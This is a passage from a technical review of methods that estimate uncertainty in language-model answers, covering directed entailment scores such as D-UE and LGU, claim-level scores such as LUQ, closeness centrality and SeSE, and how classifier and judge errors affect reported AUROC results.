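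They compared 12 existing scores with and without D-UE. On CoQA with Llama 2, their charts show an improvement for every one. They report exact values for 11 of the scores, omitting semantic entropy, on the other three combinations of model and dataset. The following table gives the AUROC of seven of these scores, first alone and then averaged with D-UE:

| Existing score | CoQA, GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA, Llama 2 | NLQuAD, Llama 2 |
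|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups (NumSet) | 0.510 → 0.666 | 0.848 → 0.942 | 0.556 → 0.912 |
| Average word overlap | 0.604 → 0.647 | 0.817 → 0.937 | 0.887 → 0.935 |
| Eccentricity, contradiction | 0.574 → 0.668 | 0.916 → 0.944 | 0.664 → 0.941 |
| Degree, contradiction | 0.665 → 0.674 | 0.961 → 0.966 | 0.852 → 0.968 |
| Eigenvalue score, entailment | 0.677 → 0.681 | 0.961 → 0.959 | 0.967 → 0.984 |
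| Degree, entailment | 0.676 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.965 | 0.966 → 0.982 |
| Degree, Jaccard | 0.654 → 0.669 | 0.953 → 0.958 | 0.997 → 0.984 |

Adding D-UE raised the AUROC in 30 of the 33 comparisons, so the claim that it improves most existing scores is accurate. But the weakest scores gained the most. On CoQA with GPT-3.5, NumSet rose from little better than guessing to 0.666, while the best undirected score rose only from 0.677 to 0.681.

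On the other two datasets, TriviaQA and NLQuAD, the best undirected score alone did better than any combination with D-UE. On TriviaQA, the entailment degree score had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.966 for the best combination. On NLQuAD, the Jaccard degree score had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.984. The best undirected score also had a higher AUARC than the best combination, at 0.852 versus 0.849 on TriviaQA and 0.537 versus 0.528 on NLQuAD.

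Da and colleagues give no error bars. A standard approximation puts the sampling error of a single AUROC near 0.68 at about 0.006 for the roughly 8,000 questions in CoQA. Comparing two scores on the same questions is more precise, but a gain of 0.004 is still too small to support a firm conclusion.

On CoQA with GPT-3.5, the strongest evidence for D-UE is the improvement in AUARC. The best undirected score reached 0.537, while every combination with D-UE reached between 0.547 and 0.563. Even NumSet rose from 0.425 to 0.561, although its combined AUROC was below that of the best undirected scores. D-UE may be good at identifying the safest answers, which influence AUARC most because they are the last to be rejected. The accuracies may also have changed along with the scores. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-3.5 marked the original answers or the rewritten ones.

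Some of the results are surprisingly high. Several undirected scores exceeded 0.95 on TriviaQA, while the best values from Kuhn, Nikitin, Liang and their colleagues were between 0.83 and 0.88. An AUROC of 0.997 on NLQuAD would mean that word overlap between samples almost perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, on questions that need long, open-ended answers. Perhaps very few of these answers passed the 0.7 threshold, which would make the AUROC unstable. This is hard to check because the result tables don't give the share of answers marked right.

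AUARC and AUROC also rank the scores differently on NLQuAD. Average word overlap ranked only seventh among the 11 undirected scores by AUROC but second by AUARC. A gap this large suggests that the two measures may not have been computed from the same marks, and it makes small differences in either one harder to trust.

### What could explain the gains

Combining D-UE with the existing score adds word overlap and separate entailment probabilities for each direction, uses rewritten answers, and averages two scores instead of using one. Averaging alone often helps, because two imperfect scores make partly different mistakes.

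NumSet counts the groups of answers that entail each other. Two-way entailment is rare among long answers, so most answers probably form their own groups and the count hardly varies between questions. Almost any graded score would improve such a count. Averaging NumSet with Lin and colleagues' undirected eigenvalue score would probably have produced much of the same gain, but Da and colleagues didn't test this combination.

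Word overlap could explain part of D-UE's improvement on NLQuAD. D-UE raised the AUROC of the entailment-based eigenvalue score from 0.967 to 0.984, but it also added Jaccard similarity, which that score had lacked. The three Jaccard scores did well on NLQuAD without using entailment, with AUROCs of 0.949, 0.951 and 0.997.

Da and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting the answers in an ablation with three of the existing scores, comparing each score alone with combinations that used the original and the rewritten answers. For NumSet, they report that rewriting helped but that adding the directed score helped more, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from rewriting alone. However, the ablation doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effects of word overlap or averaging, and NumSet is the easiest score to improve.

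The most useful missing result is how well D-UE performs without a second score. On CoQA with GPT-3.5, nearly all the combinations have AUROCs between 0.666 and 0.681, regardless of which score is combined with D-UE, so D-UE alone might have been about as good as the best undirected scores. This is only a guess, because the combined AUROC also depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated.

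The tables also lack a control that makes the same matrix symmetric. This control would compute an eigenvalue score from the rewritten answers, word overlap and averaged entailment, then combine it with the same second score in the same way, so it would differ from D-UE only in ignoring direction. If it performed as well as D-UE, the directed edges would be unnecessary. Da and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models and that there may be better ways to combine the directed score with others, but they don't discuss this control.

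### Later versions and independent tests

Da and colleagues posted the paper on 1 July 2024 and revised it a week later. As of September 2025, its record listed no further revision and no journal or conference.

Later comparisons have mostly left D-UE out. Dong and colleagues compared their black-box scores with discrete semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, but not with D-UE, the earlier directed method. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists 35 methods and tests 24, but D-UE isn't on the list. Wang and Zhang note that entailment has a direction, but they average the probabilities for the two directions in each pair.

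One independent test exists. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, present a software library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true. It includes D-UE under the name "Directional Entailment Graph". They tested it as a score of its own on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and on factual claims from 50 biographies in FactScore-Bio. The AUROC values below compare it with three symmetric scores that also use several sampled answers:

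| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | FactScore-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: D-UE | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3 8B: semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3 8B: eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B: kernel language entropy | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o-mini: D-UE | 0.778 | 0.736 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini: semantic entropy | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini: eccentricity | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
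| GPT-4o-mini: kernel language entropy | 0.820 | 0.706 | 0.678 |

D-UE had the lowest AUROC of the four on TriviaQA and FactScore-Bio with both models. On TriviaQA with Llama 3, it was at least 0.047 below the others. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error of one AUROC is about 0.015, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Da and colleagues reported much higher values on TriviaQA, above 0.93 for every combination, but they used a different model and marked answers differently.

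The mathematics problems in GSM8K are an exception. With Llama 3, D-UE had the best AUROC of the four scores, and with GPT-4o-mini it came second, almost level with semantic entropy. Word overlap may have helped, because solutions that reach different results usually contain different numbers. However, a lead of about 0.03 with one model is weak evidence, and the test doesn't separate the effect of word overlap from that of entailment.

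Yaldiz and colleagues don't say whether their version rewrites the answers as full statements or how it handles complex eigenvalues. If it omits the rewriting, their test underestimates how well the full method performs on short answers like those in TriviaQA.

The test also compares D-UE with scores that use different formulas, so it can't isolate the effect of direction. The closest undirected counterpart is Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score. The *TruthTorchLM* library includes both scores, according to its description on PyPI, the Python software repository, so a few lines of code could run them on the same samples. Of the two, Yaldiz and colleagues' published results include only D-UE.

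## Breaking answers into claims: completing short answers and scoring long ones

Da and colleagues break each answer into claims and use the question to complete any claim that is only a fragment. They then build D-UE's graph from these revised answers rather than the model's original ones. Methods for long answers also extract claims, but they do so to score each claim separately, because a single biography can mix true statements with false ones.

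### Completing short answers

Da and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 answers that Llama 2 13B gave to a CoQA question, "How many students became heroes?" The right answer is three. One sample was "These three" and another was a list of three names. Anyone who has read the accompanying story can see that these agree, but the list and the sentence "Three students became heroes" have a similarity near zero, whether measured by entailment or by shared words.

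Claim-level augmentation turns such fragments into full statements:

1. Llama 3 8B extracts the claims from an answer. The prompt asks for claims of fewer than 15 words that make sense on their own, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to.
2. The same model receives the question and one claim at a time, and fills in whatever is missing.
3. The program joins the completed claims into one text, which replaces the original answer.

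Low-quality answers stay unchanged so that the rewriting doesn't hide errors that belong in the evaluation. The program finds these answers with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text.

Here are four of the answers before and after, with the middle two paraphrased:

| Sampled answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| These three | Three students became heroes |
| A list of three students' names | A statement that these three named students became heroes |
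| Andrew and two friends "went to help" Nicholle Price | All of them "helped" Price and became heroes |
| All three high | Three high school students became heroes |

Da and colleagues use heat maps to show the entailment probability of each ordered pair in this answer set before and after rewriting. The fragments had a very low probability of entailing the other answers, and rewriting raised it. A map of the differences shows that the probability fell for some pairs.

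Rewriting the list of names reveals a one-way entailment. The rewritten list entails "Three students became heroes" because it names three students, but that sentence doesn't entail the names.

It is hard to tell how much the rewriting contributes to D-UE's results. The ablation chart compares three versions of each score, but the paper describes the middle one inconsistently. It is the existing score combined with D-UE on the original answers according to the caption, but the existing score with rewritten answers according to the text. The same improvement could therefore come from either the directed score or the rewriting, so we can't tell from the chart which helps more.

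Da and colleagues credit the procedure to a 2024 paper by Choi and Ferrara on matching claims for fact-checking, but both of its parts are older. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) described how to turn a question and its answer into a statement. *Decontextualization* (Eunsol Choi and colleagues, 2021) defined the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense outside its document and keeps its original meaning.

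Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, which also supplies the missing context and can't change the answer. Da and colleagues don't compare their rewriting with this simpler method.

### When rewriting changes the answer

Two of the four rewritten answers above add information that wasn't in the originals. "Went to help" became "helped", although someone can go to help and fail. The fragment "All three high" became "Three high school students became heroes", although neither the answer nor the question mentions a school. The rewriting prompt contains only the question and the claim, so the word "school" must have come from Llama 3 itself.

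The guess is plausible, but it changes the graph. "Three high school students became heroes" entails "Three students became heroes" but not the reverse, so the completed fragment is now one of the more specific answers. As in the earlier example with years and decades, the directed score depends on how many answers are more specific, and here the extra detail may not have come from the tested model.

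A more serious risk is that the rewriting model might add facts from its own knowledge. Suppose the tested model answers "in May" when asked about a famous bridge, and Llama 3 completes this as "The bridge opened in May 1937". If it does the same for other fragments, the answers will agree on a year that the tested model didn't give. The score then partly measures Llama 3's knowledge. A regular expression can recognise malformed answers, but not a fluent sentence with an added fact.

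The NLI model could check each rewritten answer by testing whether the question and original answer together entail it. This would probably catch some additions. But the answers are rewritten because the model has difficulty with fragments, so it would be least reliable where the check matters most. People would have to compare a sample of the original and rewritten answers by hand. Da and colleagues present one answer set as a case study and don't report how often rewriting changes the meaning.

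### Repeating the question raises word overlap

Rewriting also affects the Jaccard similarity that D-UE adds to the entailment probabilities. "Three" and "Five" share no words, so their similarity is 0. "Three students became heroes" and "Five students became heroes" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6. The rewritten answers conflict as much as the short ones, but their similarity is higher because both repeat words from the question.

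For two answers with no entailment between them and a Jaccard similarity of J, the directed score is

```
U = 1 + (2 − J) / (2 + J)
```

The score is 2.00 for the short answers, correctly indicating two meanings, but 1.54 for the rewritten answers. If a longer question led to statements with 18 words in common and one different word each, J would be 0.9 and the score would fall to 1.38. Two equally serious disagreements can therefore get different scores just because one question is longer.

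In the complete method, the better entailment probabilities from rewriting may well outweigh the distortion, especially for fragments like "These three". But the distortion is easy to avoid by leaving the question's words out of the overlap calculation, or by dropping word overlap once the answers are full statements.

### One score for each claim

Long answers need a different approach. Two sampled biographies of the same person will rarely entail each other, because each contains details that the other lacks. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite problem with graded similarity, where existing methods gave unexpectedly high scores to all pairs of long answers. Even a reliable score for the whole biography wouldn't show which statements to doubt.

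Claim-level methods instead extract the claims from an answer and check each one against other sampled answers. A claim here is the smallest separate piece of information in a text. The simplest score is the share of the N sampled answers that entail the claim:

```
confidence(c) = (number of sampled answers that entail c) / N
```

Researchers usually call this self-consistency. It is the same directed share used earlier to distinguish "in the 1920s" from "in 1926". A biography can entail "Snedden was an Australian politician", but that sentence can't entail the biography, so the comparison only makes sense in one direction. The score also applies to a particular claim, whereas D-UE gives a single number for a whole answer set.

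The scores depend on how the claims are extracted. Da and colleagues' extraction prompt includes an example in which three sentences about a tennis match become seven claims. One claim gives the result of the match, and another gives the result and the day. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, ask instead for the smallest possible facts without repetition. Keeping both versions counts some information twice, but it lets the claim about the result get a high score even if the claim that adds the day gets a low one.

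Extraction can also fail because claims depend on each other. To stand alone, "She resigned a year later" needs a name and a date from earlier sentences, and a mistake in either would make a true statement false. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can be separated from their context.

Even a well-extracted claim can have low support because the other answers left it out. If only one of ten biographies mentions a politician's law degree, the degree may be made up, or the other nine may have omitted it for brevity. Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies avoids this ambiguity by directly questioning the model about each claim, but it requires more calls to the model.

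### LUQ: support from whole answers

LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) checks sentences instead of smaller claims. An NLI model takes a sentence from one answer as the hypothesis and another sampled answer as the premise. An answer's confidence is the average result over all its sentences and all the other samples. The uncertainty for the question is one minus the average confidence of the answers.

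The method leaves out the neutral label and calculates a sentence's support from another answer as e/(e + c), where e and c are the entailment and contradiction probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that neutral sentences generally don't affect how factual an answer is. But neutral is also the right label when the other answer doesn't mention the subject. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, the support is 0.67, as though the other answer mostly supported the sentence.

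Zhang and colleagues say they measure entailment rather than the absence of contradiction because irrelevant answers may not contradict each other. Lin and colleagues made the same point about the answers on the plague in Athens. But without the neutral label, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to one, so LUQ's entailment score is the same as the absence of contradiction. The score therefore can't distinguish irrelevance from support in the way Zhang and colleagues intended.

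They tested LUQ on biographies from FActScore, a dataset and tool for checking generated claims against Wikipedia. The test measured how strongly uncertainty correlated with the factual accuracy of the first answer. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1. These are the average correlations over six models, among them GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro:

| Score | Average correlation with factual accuracy |
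|---|---|
| Number of groups | −0.23 |
| Degree score | −0.40 |
| Eigenvalue score | −0.50 |
| Average word overlap | −0.57 |
| SelfCheckNLI | −0.69 |
| LUQ | −0.73 |

The graph scores that compare whole answers did worse on average than simple word overlap. SelfCheckNLI, an earlier method that also checks sentences against sampled answers, did nearly as well as LUQ, and slightly better for two of the six models when Zhang and colleagues correlated ranks instead of values. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking sentences separately, and little from LUQ's formula.

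LUQ's correlation ranged from −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to −0.60 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the six models and declined about 13% of the questions, so it gave few highly uncertain answers for the score to detect. For the other models, refusing the most uncertain 15% of questions raised factual accuracy by five to seven percentage points. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.0%.

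These results all concern whole biographies, so they show that LUQ can identify people a model has little information about, but not that it can find the false sentence in an otherwise accurate biography. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants, and both did better than the original. LUQ-Atomic breaks answers into smaller facts, and LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with the best-matching sentence in another answer.

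### The claim–response graph

Jiang and colleagues do score individual claims, and they use more than the number of answers that support each one. Their method builds a graph with two kinds of nodes, sampled answers and claims:

1. The model gives one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and several more by random sampling.
2. The model breaks five of these answers into claims and merges the resulting lists.
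3. For every answer and claim, the model judges whether the answer supports the claim. If it does, an edge connects them.
4. A measure of how central a claim is in the graph gives the claim's confidence.

Entailment has a direction, so the result of merging depends on the order of the claims. The model adds a claim to the list only if no claim already there entails it. If "the bridge opened in 1926" comes first, the model leaves out "the bridge opened in the 1920s". In the opposite order, it keeps both. Merging can therefore drop a true general claim because a more specific but false claim came first.

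In the completed graph, each edge means that an answer entails a claim, but paths can follow edges in either direction. Suppose three longer answers describe our imaginary bridge. All three describe it as steel. The first two give its opening year as 1926, and the third gives 1929. Only the first mentions a toll.

The number of edges at a claim is its degree, which is self-consistency before dividing by the number of answers. Closeness, the measure that worked best, also takes account of the rest of the graph. In a connected graph, it is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Our graph has seven nodes, so each claim has six others:

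| Claim | Share of answers that support it | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is made of steel | 3/3 | 9 | 0.67 |
| It opened in 1926 | 2/3 | 13 | 0.46 |
| It charges a toll | 1/3 | 15 | 0.40 |
| It opened in 1929 | 1/3 | 17 | 0.35 |

Self-consistency gives the last two claims the same score, since exactly one answer supports each. Closeness ranks the toll higher because the answer that mentions it also contains two widely supported claims. This is reasonable if answers that are right about some things tend to be right about others. But a false detail also scores higher when it appears in an otherwise accurate answer, and the calculation doesn't account for the contradiction between the two dates.

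The experiments used 100 subjects from FActScore and 100 from PopQA, a dataset with a wider range of subjects. Each setting had more than 2,000 claims on average, which GPT-4 Turbo marked as true or false using Wikipedia. The following AUROC values are for ten sampled answers:

| | FActScore, GPT-3.5 | FActScore, GPT-4 | FActScore, Llama 3 70B | PopQA, GPT-3.5 | PopQA, GPT-4 | PopQA, Llama 3 70B |
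|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Self-consistency | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| Self-consistency plus stated confidence | 0.879 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| PageRank | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.764 | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.734 |
| Closeness | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.867 | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.784 |

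Closeness centrality came first in all six columns, and in all six comparisons with five answers. Using the graph isn't enough to beat self-consistency, though. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits a claim, did worse in five of the six columns, and two other centrality measures did worse in all six.

Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to lie further from other claims than true ones do, which explains why distance is informative. Closeness probably also helps by breaking ties. With five answers, self-consistency can take only six values, so many claims have the same score. Closeness beat self-consistency by an average of 0.043 in AUROC with five answers, but by only 0.030 with ten, when ties are less common. If breaking ties explains much of the gain, any sensible way of breaking them should achieve some of it.

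### A claim's path through a hierarchy

SeSE, or Semantic Structural Entropy, uses the same kind of graph but calculates a different score. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, extract claims only from the model's most probable answer and check them against ten random samples. They then fit a hierarchy that gathers closely connected claims and answers into groups, and groups into larger groups. A claim's score is the sum of one entropy term for each step from the top of the hierarchy down to the claim:

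```
SeSE(c) = − Σ (g / vol) log₂(V / V_above)
```

At each step, V is the total degree of the nodes in the group, and V_above is the total for the larger group that contains it. g is the number of edges entering the group from outside, and vol is the total degree of the whole graph. Zhao and colleagues take a low sum as a sign that many answers support the claim, and a high sum as a sign that it may be false.

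On the bridge graph, however, the printed formula gives the opposite order, and the steel claim, which all the answers support, looks the most uncertain. The graph has seven edges and a total degree of 14. In the simplest hierarchy, where every node is directly below the top, the steel claim scores 3/14 × log₂(14/3), or 0.48, while each claim with only one supporting answer scores 1/14 × log₂ 14, or 0.27.

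Adding groups doesn't correct this. In a hierarchy with three groups, the claims about steel, 1926, the toll and 1929 score 0.48, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.27. A claim with few edges scores low because its g is small, so its final step adds little to the sum. We did this calculation ourselves, on a graph of three answers, which is much smaller than a real one. The results reported for SeSE are far better than guessing, so the program may reverse the order or weight the terms in a way that the formula doesn't show.

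Zhao and colleagues tested the score on 7,407 claims from two more recent models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. The AUROC values were:

| | DeepSeek, FActScore | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, FActScore | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.646 |
| Asking whether the claim is true | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
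| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| SeSE | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.859 |

SeSE did best in every column. Each column has roughly 1,850 claims, so the sampling error of each value is about 0.01. On PopQA, SeSE's lead of 0.011 for Gemini is therefore weak evidence, but its lead of 0.056 for DeepSeek is substantial.

SelfCheckGPT did surprisingly poorly. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a representative self-consistency method, but self-consistency had AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.852 in Jiang and colleagues' table. The newer models may repeat their errors more consistently, or the two groups may have implemented the baseline differently. If SelfCheckGPT is just the share of supporting answers in the same graph, SeSE's hierarchy would have to explain a gain of about 0.2, whereas closeness gained only 0.03 over self-consistency.

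Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix that SeSE also outperformed closeness, PageRank and two other centrality measures. They don't include degree, the simplest centrality measure, although comparing SeSE with it would show most directly what the hierarchy adds.

They also found that the choice of entailment judge mattered. On Gemini's PopQA claims, DeBERTa worked poorly, and GPT-5 was not notably better than the cheaper GPT-5-mini. LUQ used a version of DeBERTa, so its results might improve with a language model as the judge.

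### Simple support against graph measures

Researchers still disagree about whether the graph is worth building. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared four families of claim scores across several models and datasets, including a new set of 400 questions on science and geography. They found that a claim's average entailment probability across the sampled answers consistently performed at least as well as more complex scores. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

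This conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' finding that closeness beats self-consistency. Bouchard and colleagues' use of probabilities might explain the difference. They average degrees of entailment, which rarely produces ties, while Jiang and colleagues' version of self-consistency counts yes-or-no judgments, which produces many. If closeness helped mainly by breaking ties, it would add little to Bouchard and colleagues' averages.

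The simpler score also takes less computation because it needs claims from only the answer under review, while the graph measures need claims from several sampled answers, merged into one list. Bouchard and colleagues don't treat degree as a separate graph measure because it is equivalent to claim–response entailment. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) similarly relates degree to LUQ-Atomic, whose score for each claim differs only in how it estimates entailment. Several methods with different names therefore share most of their calculation.

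*IUQ* (2026), which proposes a method that turns each claim into a question, uses simple claim entailment and closeness as baselines. It leaves out the other centrality measures because closeness had performed best.

Bouchard and colleagues' results also give some support for directed comparison of long answers. One family of scores they tested breaks the sampled answers into claims too, and matches each claim under review to the most similar claim in every sample. It can then measure agreement with entailment, which has a direction, or with cosine similarity, which doesn't. These more elaborate scores did no better than directly testing whether each full sampled answer entails the claim. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the two approaches also compare texts of different lengths.

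With a score for each claim, a system can keep the reliable parts of an answer. Jiang and colleagues remove claims with low confidence and have the model write a new answer from the rest. On 180 FActScore subjects with GPT-3.5, using closeness improved factual accuracy by 2% to 4% over the best alternative. When 95% of the claims had to be true, it kept 70% more true claims. Bouchard and colleagues also found this kind of filtering highly effective.

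The filter can keep only claims that are on the list. If the list contains only "the bridge opened on 14 May 1926" and most samples give just the year, the filter will probably delete the whole date. If the list also contains "the bridge opened in 1926", the new answer could keep the year and leave out the day and month.

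## Errors in the entailment classifier, the correctness labels and the samples

Errors in the NLI model's entailment labels carry over into the directed graph of answers. Experiments compare the score computed from the graph with correctness labels, which often come from a language model that also makes mistakes. Even if both sets of labels are right, the samples can mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

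### Comparing the classifier with a person

McCabe and colleagues checked several ways of grouping answers against a person's judgment. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 131 short questions 100 times each, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning. Each question, such as "Name a continent on Earth", had more than one acceptable answer.

They then grouped the same answers in three ways, using an NLI model (a version of DeBERTa), GPT-4o-mini as the judge of entailment, and embeddings. The embedding method joins answers that are within a chosen distance of each other. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both joined or both kept apart. Normalised mutual information is 0 if the two groupings are independent and 1 if they are identical.

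| Grouping method | Agreement, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning | Mutual information, several meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

On questions with several meanings, the NLI model disagreed with the annotator on about 15% of pairs. A set of ten answers has 45 pairs, so it would have about seven disagreements. Some of these may be the annotator's mistakes or matters of opinion, and with only one annotator we can't tell how many.

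Unlike Kuhn and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues left the question out of the classifier's input, but it still did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o-mini. They used the classifier for their main experiments because it costs less. A classifier may not match a language model on longer texts, though. Zhao and colleagues found that DeBERTa worked poorly on one set of claims from long answers, where a language model did much better.

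None of this tests the arrows in a directed graph. The annotator decided only which answers meant the same thing, and the name of one continent doesn't imply the name of another. Testing the arrows would need people to label whether one answer implies the other, in each direction, for pairs such as "in 1926" and "in the 1920s".

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

In the consistency checks described earlier, Dong and colleagues found that 97.0% of entailment chains were transitive and 92.8% of contradictions were symmetric. They chose chains that the classifier had labelled confidently, so the test probably left out many doubtful cases.

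A chain can also pass the transitivity test even when one of its arrows is false. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's errors carry over into their graphs and that a purpose-built tool would help.

The damage from a false arrow depends on the score. LGU, a logical graph score, first finds the most specific groups of answers, those that no other group entails. It gives each one credit for the more general answers it entails, calculates the entropy of the resulting shares, and raises the result if these groups contradict each other.

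Take five answers of "in 1926" and five of "in 1929", and suppose the classifier wrongly finds that the first year entails the second. Because the answers have identical wording, it repeats the error for every such pair:

| Score | Correct labels | False entailment | All ten answers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, strict rule | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue score, averaged entailment | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1 |
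| Eigenvalue score, directed entailment | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| LGU | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |

The error does not affect strict grouping, which requires entailment in both directions. With correct labels, LGU is twice the entropy of 0.69 because the two years contradict each other. With the false entailment it falls to zero, indicating complete certainty, although half the answers contradict the other half. The directed eigenvalue score (D-UE without word overlap) moves only halfway towards certainty and is less affected than its symmetric counterpart.

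A classifier should rarely make such a crude mistake with two years, but a false arrow between any two incompatible answers would have the same effect. Even if the classifier correctly labelled the reverse order "contradiction", LGU would not detect it, because it checks for contradictions only among the most specific groups, and 1929 no longer counts as one.

If the classifier labels a pair of answers "entailment" in one order and "contradiction" in the other, both labels can't be right unless the answer that supposedly entails the other is impossible. A program could reject such arrows without running the classifier again, because it already has both labels. In Dong and colleagues' test, about 380 contradictions had a different label in the reverse order. It would be useful to know how many of those labels were "entailment" rather than "neutral".

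Missing arrows do less harm. If the classifier fails to notice that "in 1926" entails "in the 1920s", nine answers of "in 1926" and one of "in the 1920s" get an LGU of 0.33, the same as their semantic entropy, instead of 0. LGU also follows paths through the graph, so a missing arrow from A to C makes no difference if there are arrows from A to B and from B to C. But following paths also spreads the effect of a false arrow, since the answer at its start gets credit for every answer that can be reached from its end.

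### The cost of checking every ordered pair

Comparing every pair of 20 answers in both orders takes 380 classifier runs per question, or 380,000 for a test with 1,000 questions. Greedy grouping needs between 38 and 380 runs for the same 20 answers, depending on how many meanings they have. D-UE can't save runs in this way because its matrix has a separate cell for every ordered pair.

Checking entailment in both directions for every pair of 20 answers takes 380 comparisons. This is practical with a small classifier, but a language model judge would need a separate call for each comparison, while generating the answers took only 20 calls. Even though the prompts and replies are short, the comparisons could easily take more compute than the sampling. Asking about both directions in one prompt would halve the number of calls.

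Many samples have identical wording, so a program can also compare only the distinct wordings and reuse the results. If 20 answers contain eight wordings, this reduces the classifier runs from 380 to 56. McCabe and colleagues instead reduced the number of questions, using a random fifth of SQuAD and, for the comparison of entropy estimates, a quarter of HotpotQA.

Dong and colleagues also report that the computation for LGU grows with the square of the number of answers, while kernel language entropy needs matrix calculations that grow with the cube. The difference hardly matters for 10 or 20 answers, because operations on such a small matrix take far less time than hundreds of classifier runs.

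### How the judge treats vague answers

GPT-3.5 marked the answers as right or wrong in the tests of both D-UE and LGU. If a judge makes random mistakes, every uncertainty score looks worse. For example, if half the answers are right and the judge reverses 5% of the marks at random, an AUROC of 0.85 falls to about 0.82. The ranking of methods should stay roughly the same.

Systematic mistakes are more serious because they can favour one method over another. For example, if the reference answer is "1926", a lenient judge may accept a vague answer such as "in the 1920s" while a strict one rejects it.

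Here are four imaginary questions about when different bridges opened. The scores are the directed eigenvalue scores calculated earlier, with idealised entailment and no word overlap:

| Ten sampled answers | Answer being marked | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Directed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decades, one year | The right decade | right | wrong | 1.10 |
| Nine decades, one year | The right decade | right | wrong | 1.10 |
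| Nine years, one decade | The right year | right | right | 1.90 |
| Nine years, one decade | A wrong year in the right decade | wrong | wrong | 1.90 |

The directed score has an AUROC of 0.83 with the lenient marks and 0.17 with the strict marks, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the arrows swaps these two results. Semantic entropy, averaged entailment and LGU each give all four answer sets the same score, so their AUROC is 0.5 with either set of marks.

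The rule for judging correctness can therefore affect which direction of entailment appears to work. With a lenient judge, a score does better if it assigns low uncertainty to general answers, because they are easier to get right. With a strict judge, it does better if it assigns them high uncertainty, as a sign that the model doesn't know the details.

The instructions to GPT-3.5 probably differed in this respect. Dong and colleagues asked it whether the answer expressed "the same meaning" as a reference answer. Under that instruction, read literally, a decade would be marked wrong when the reference is a year. LGU gives low uncertainty to a set of answers that mostly name the decade, so marking the decade wrong would count against LGU.

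Da and colleagues followed Lin and colleagues and counted ratings above 0.7 as correct. Judging by McCabe and colleagues' adaptation of it, Lin and colleagues' prompt asked how consistent an answer was with the reference. An answer that gives a decade is consistent with any year in it, so GPT-3.5 may have accepted more vague answers for D-UE than for LGU. But such an answer could reasonably be rated 0.65 or 0.75, and only the higher rating would count as correct.

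Marking answers at several levels of detail, as Yona and colleagues do, would make this choice explicit. Researchers could then report separately how well a score predicts errors about the decade and errors about the year.

Exact replication is also becoming difficult. McCabe and colleagues had to switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini to judge entailment because OpenAI was retiring the older model. A different model may classify vague answers differently, even with the same prompt.

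### How answer length affects the marks

Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.3. McCabe and colleagues object that reference answers can be very short and that some models are wordier than others, though wordiness has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

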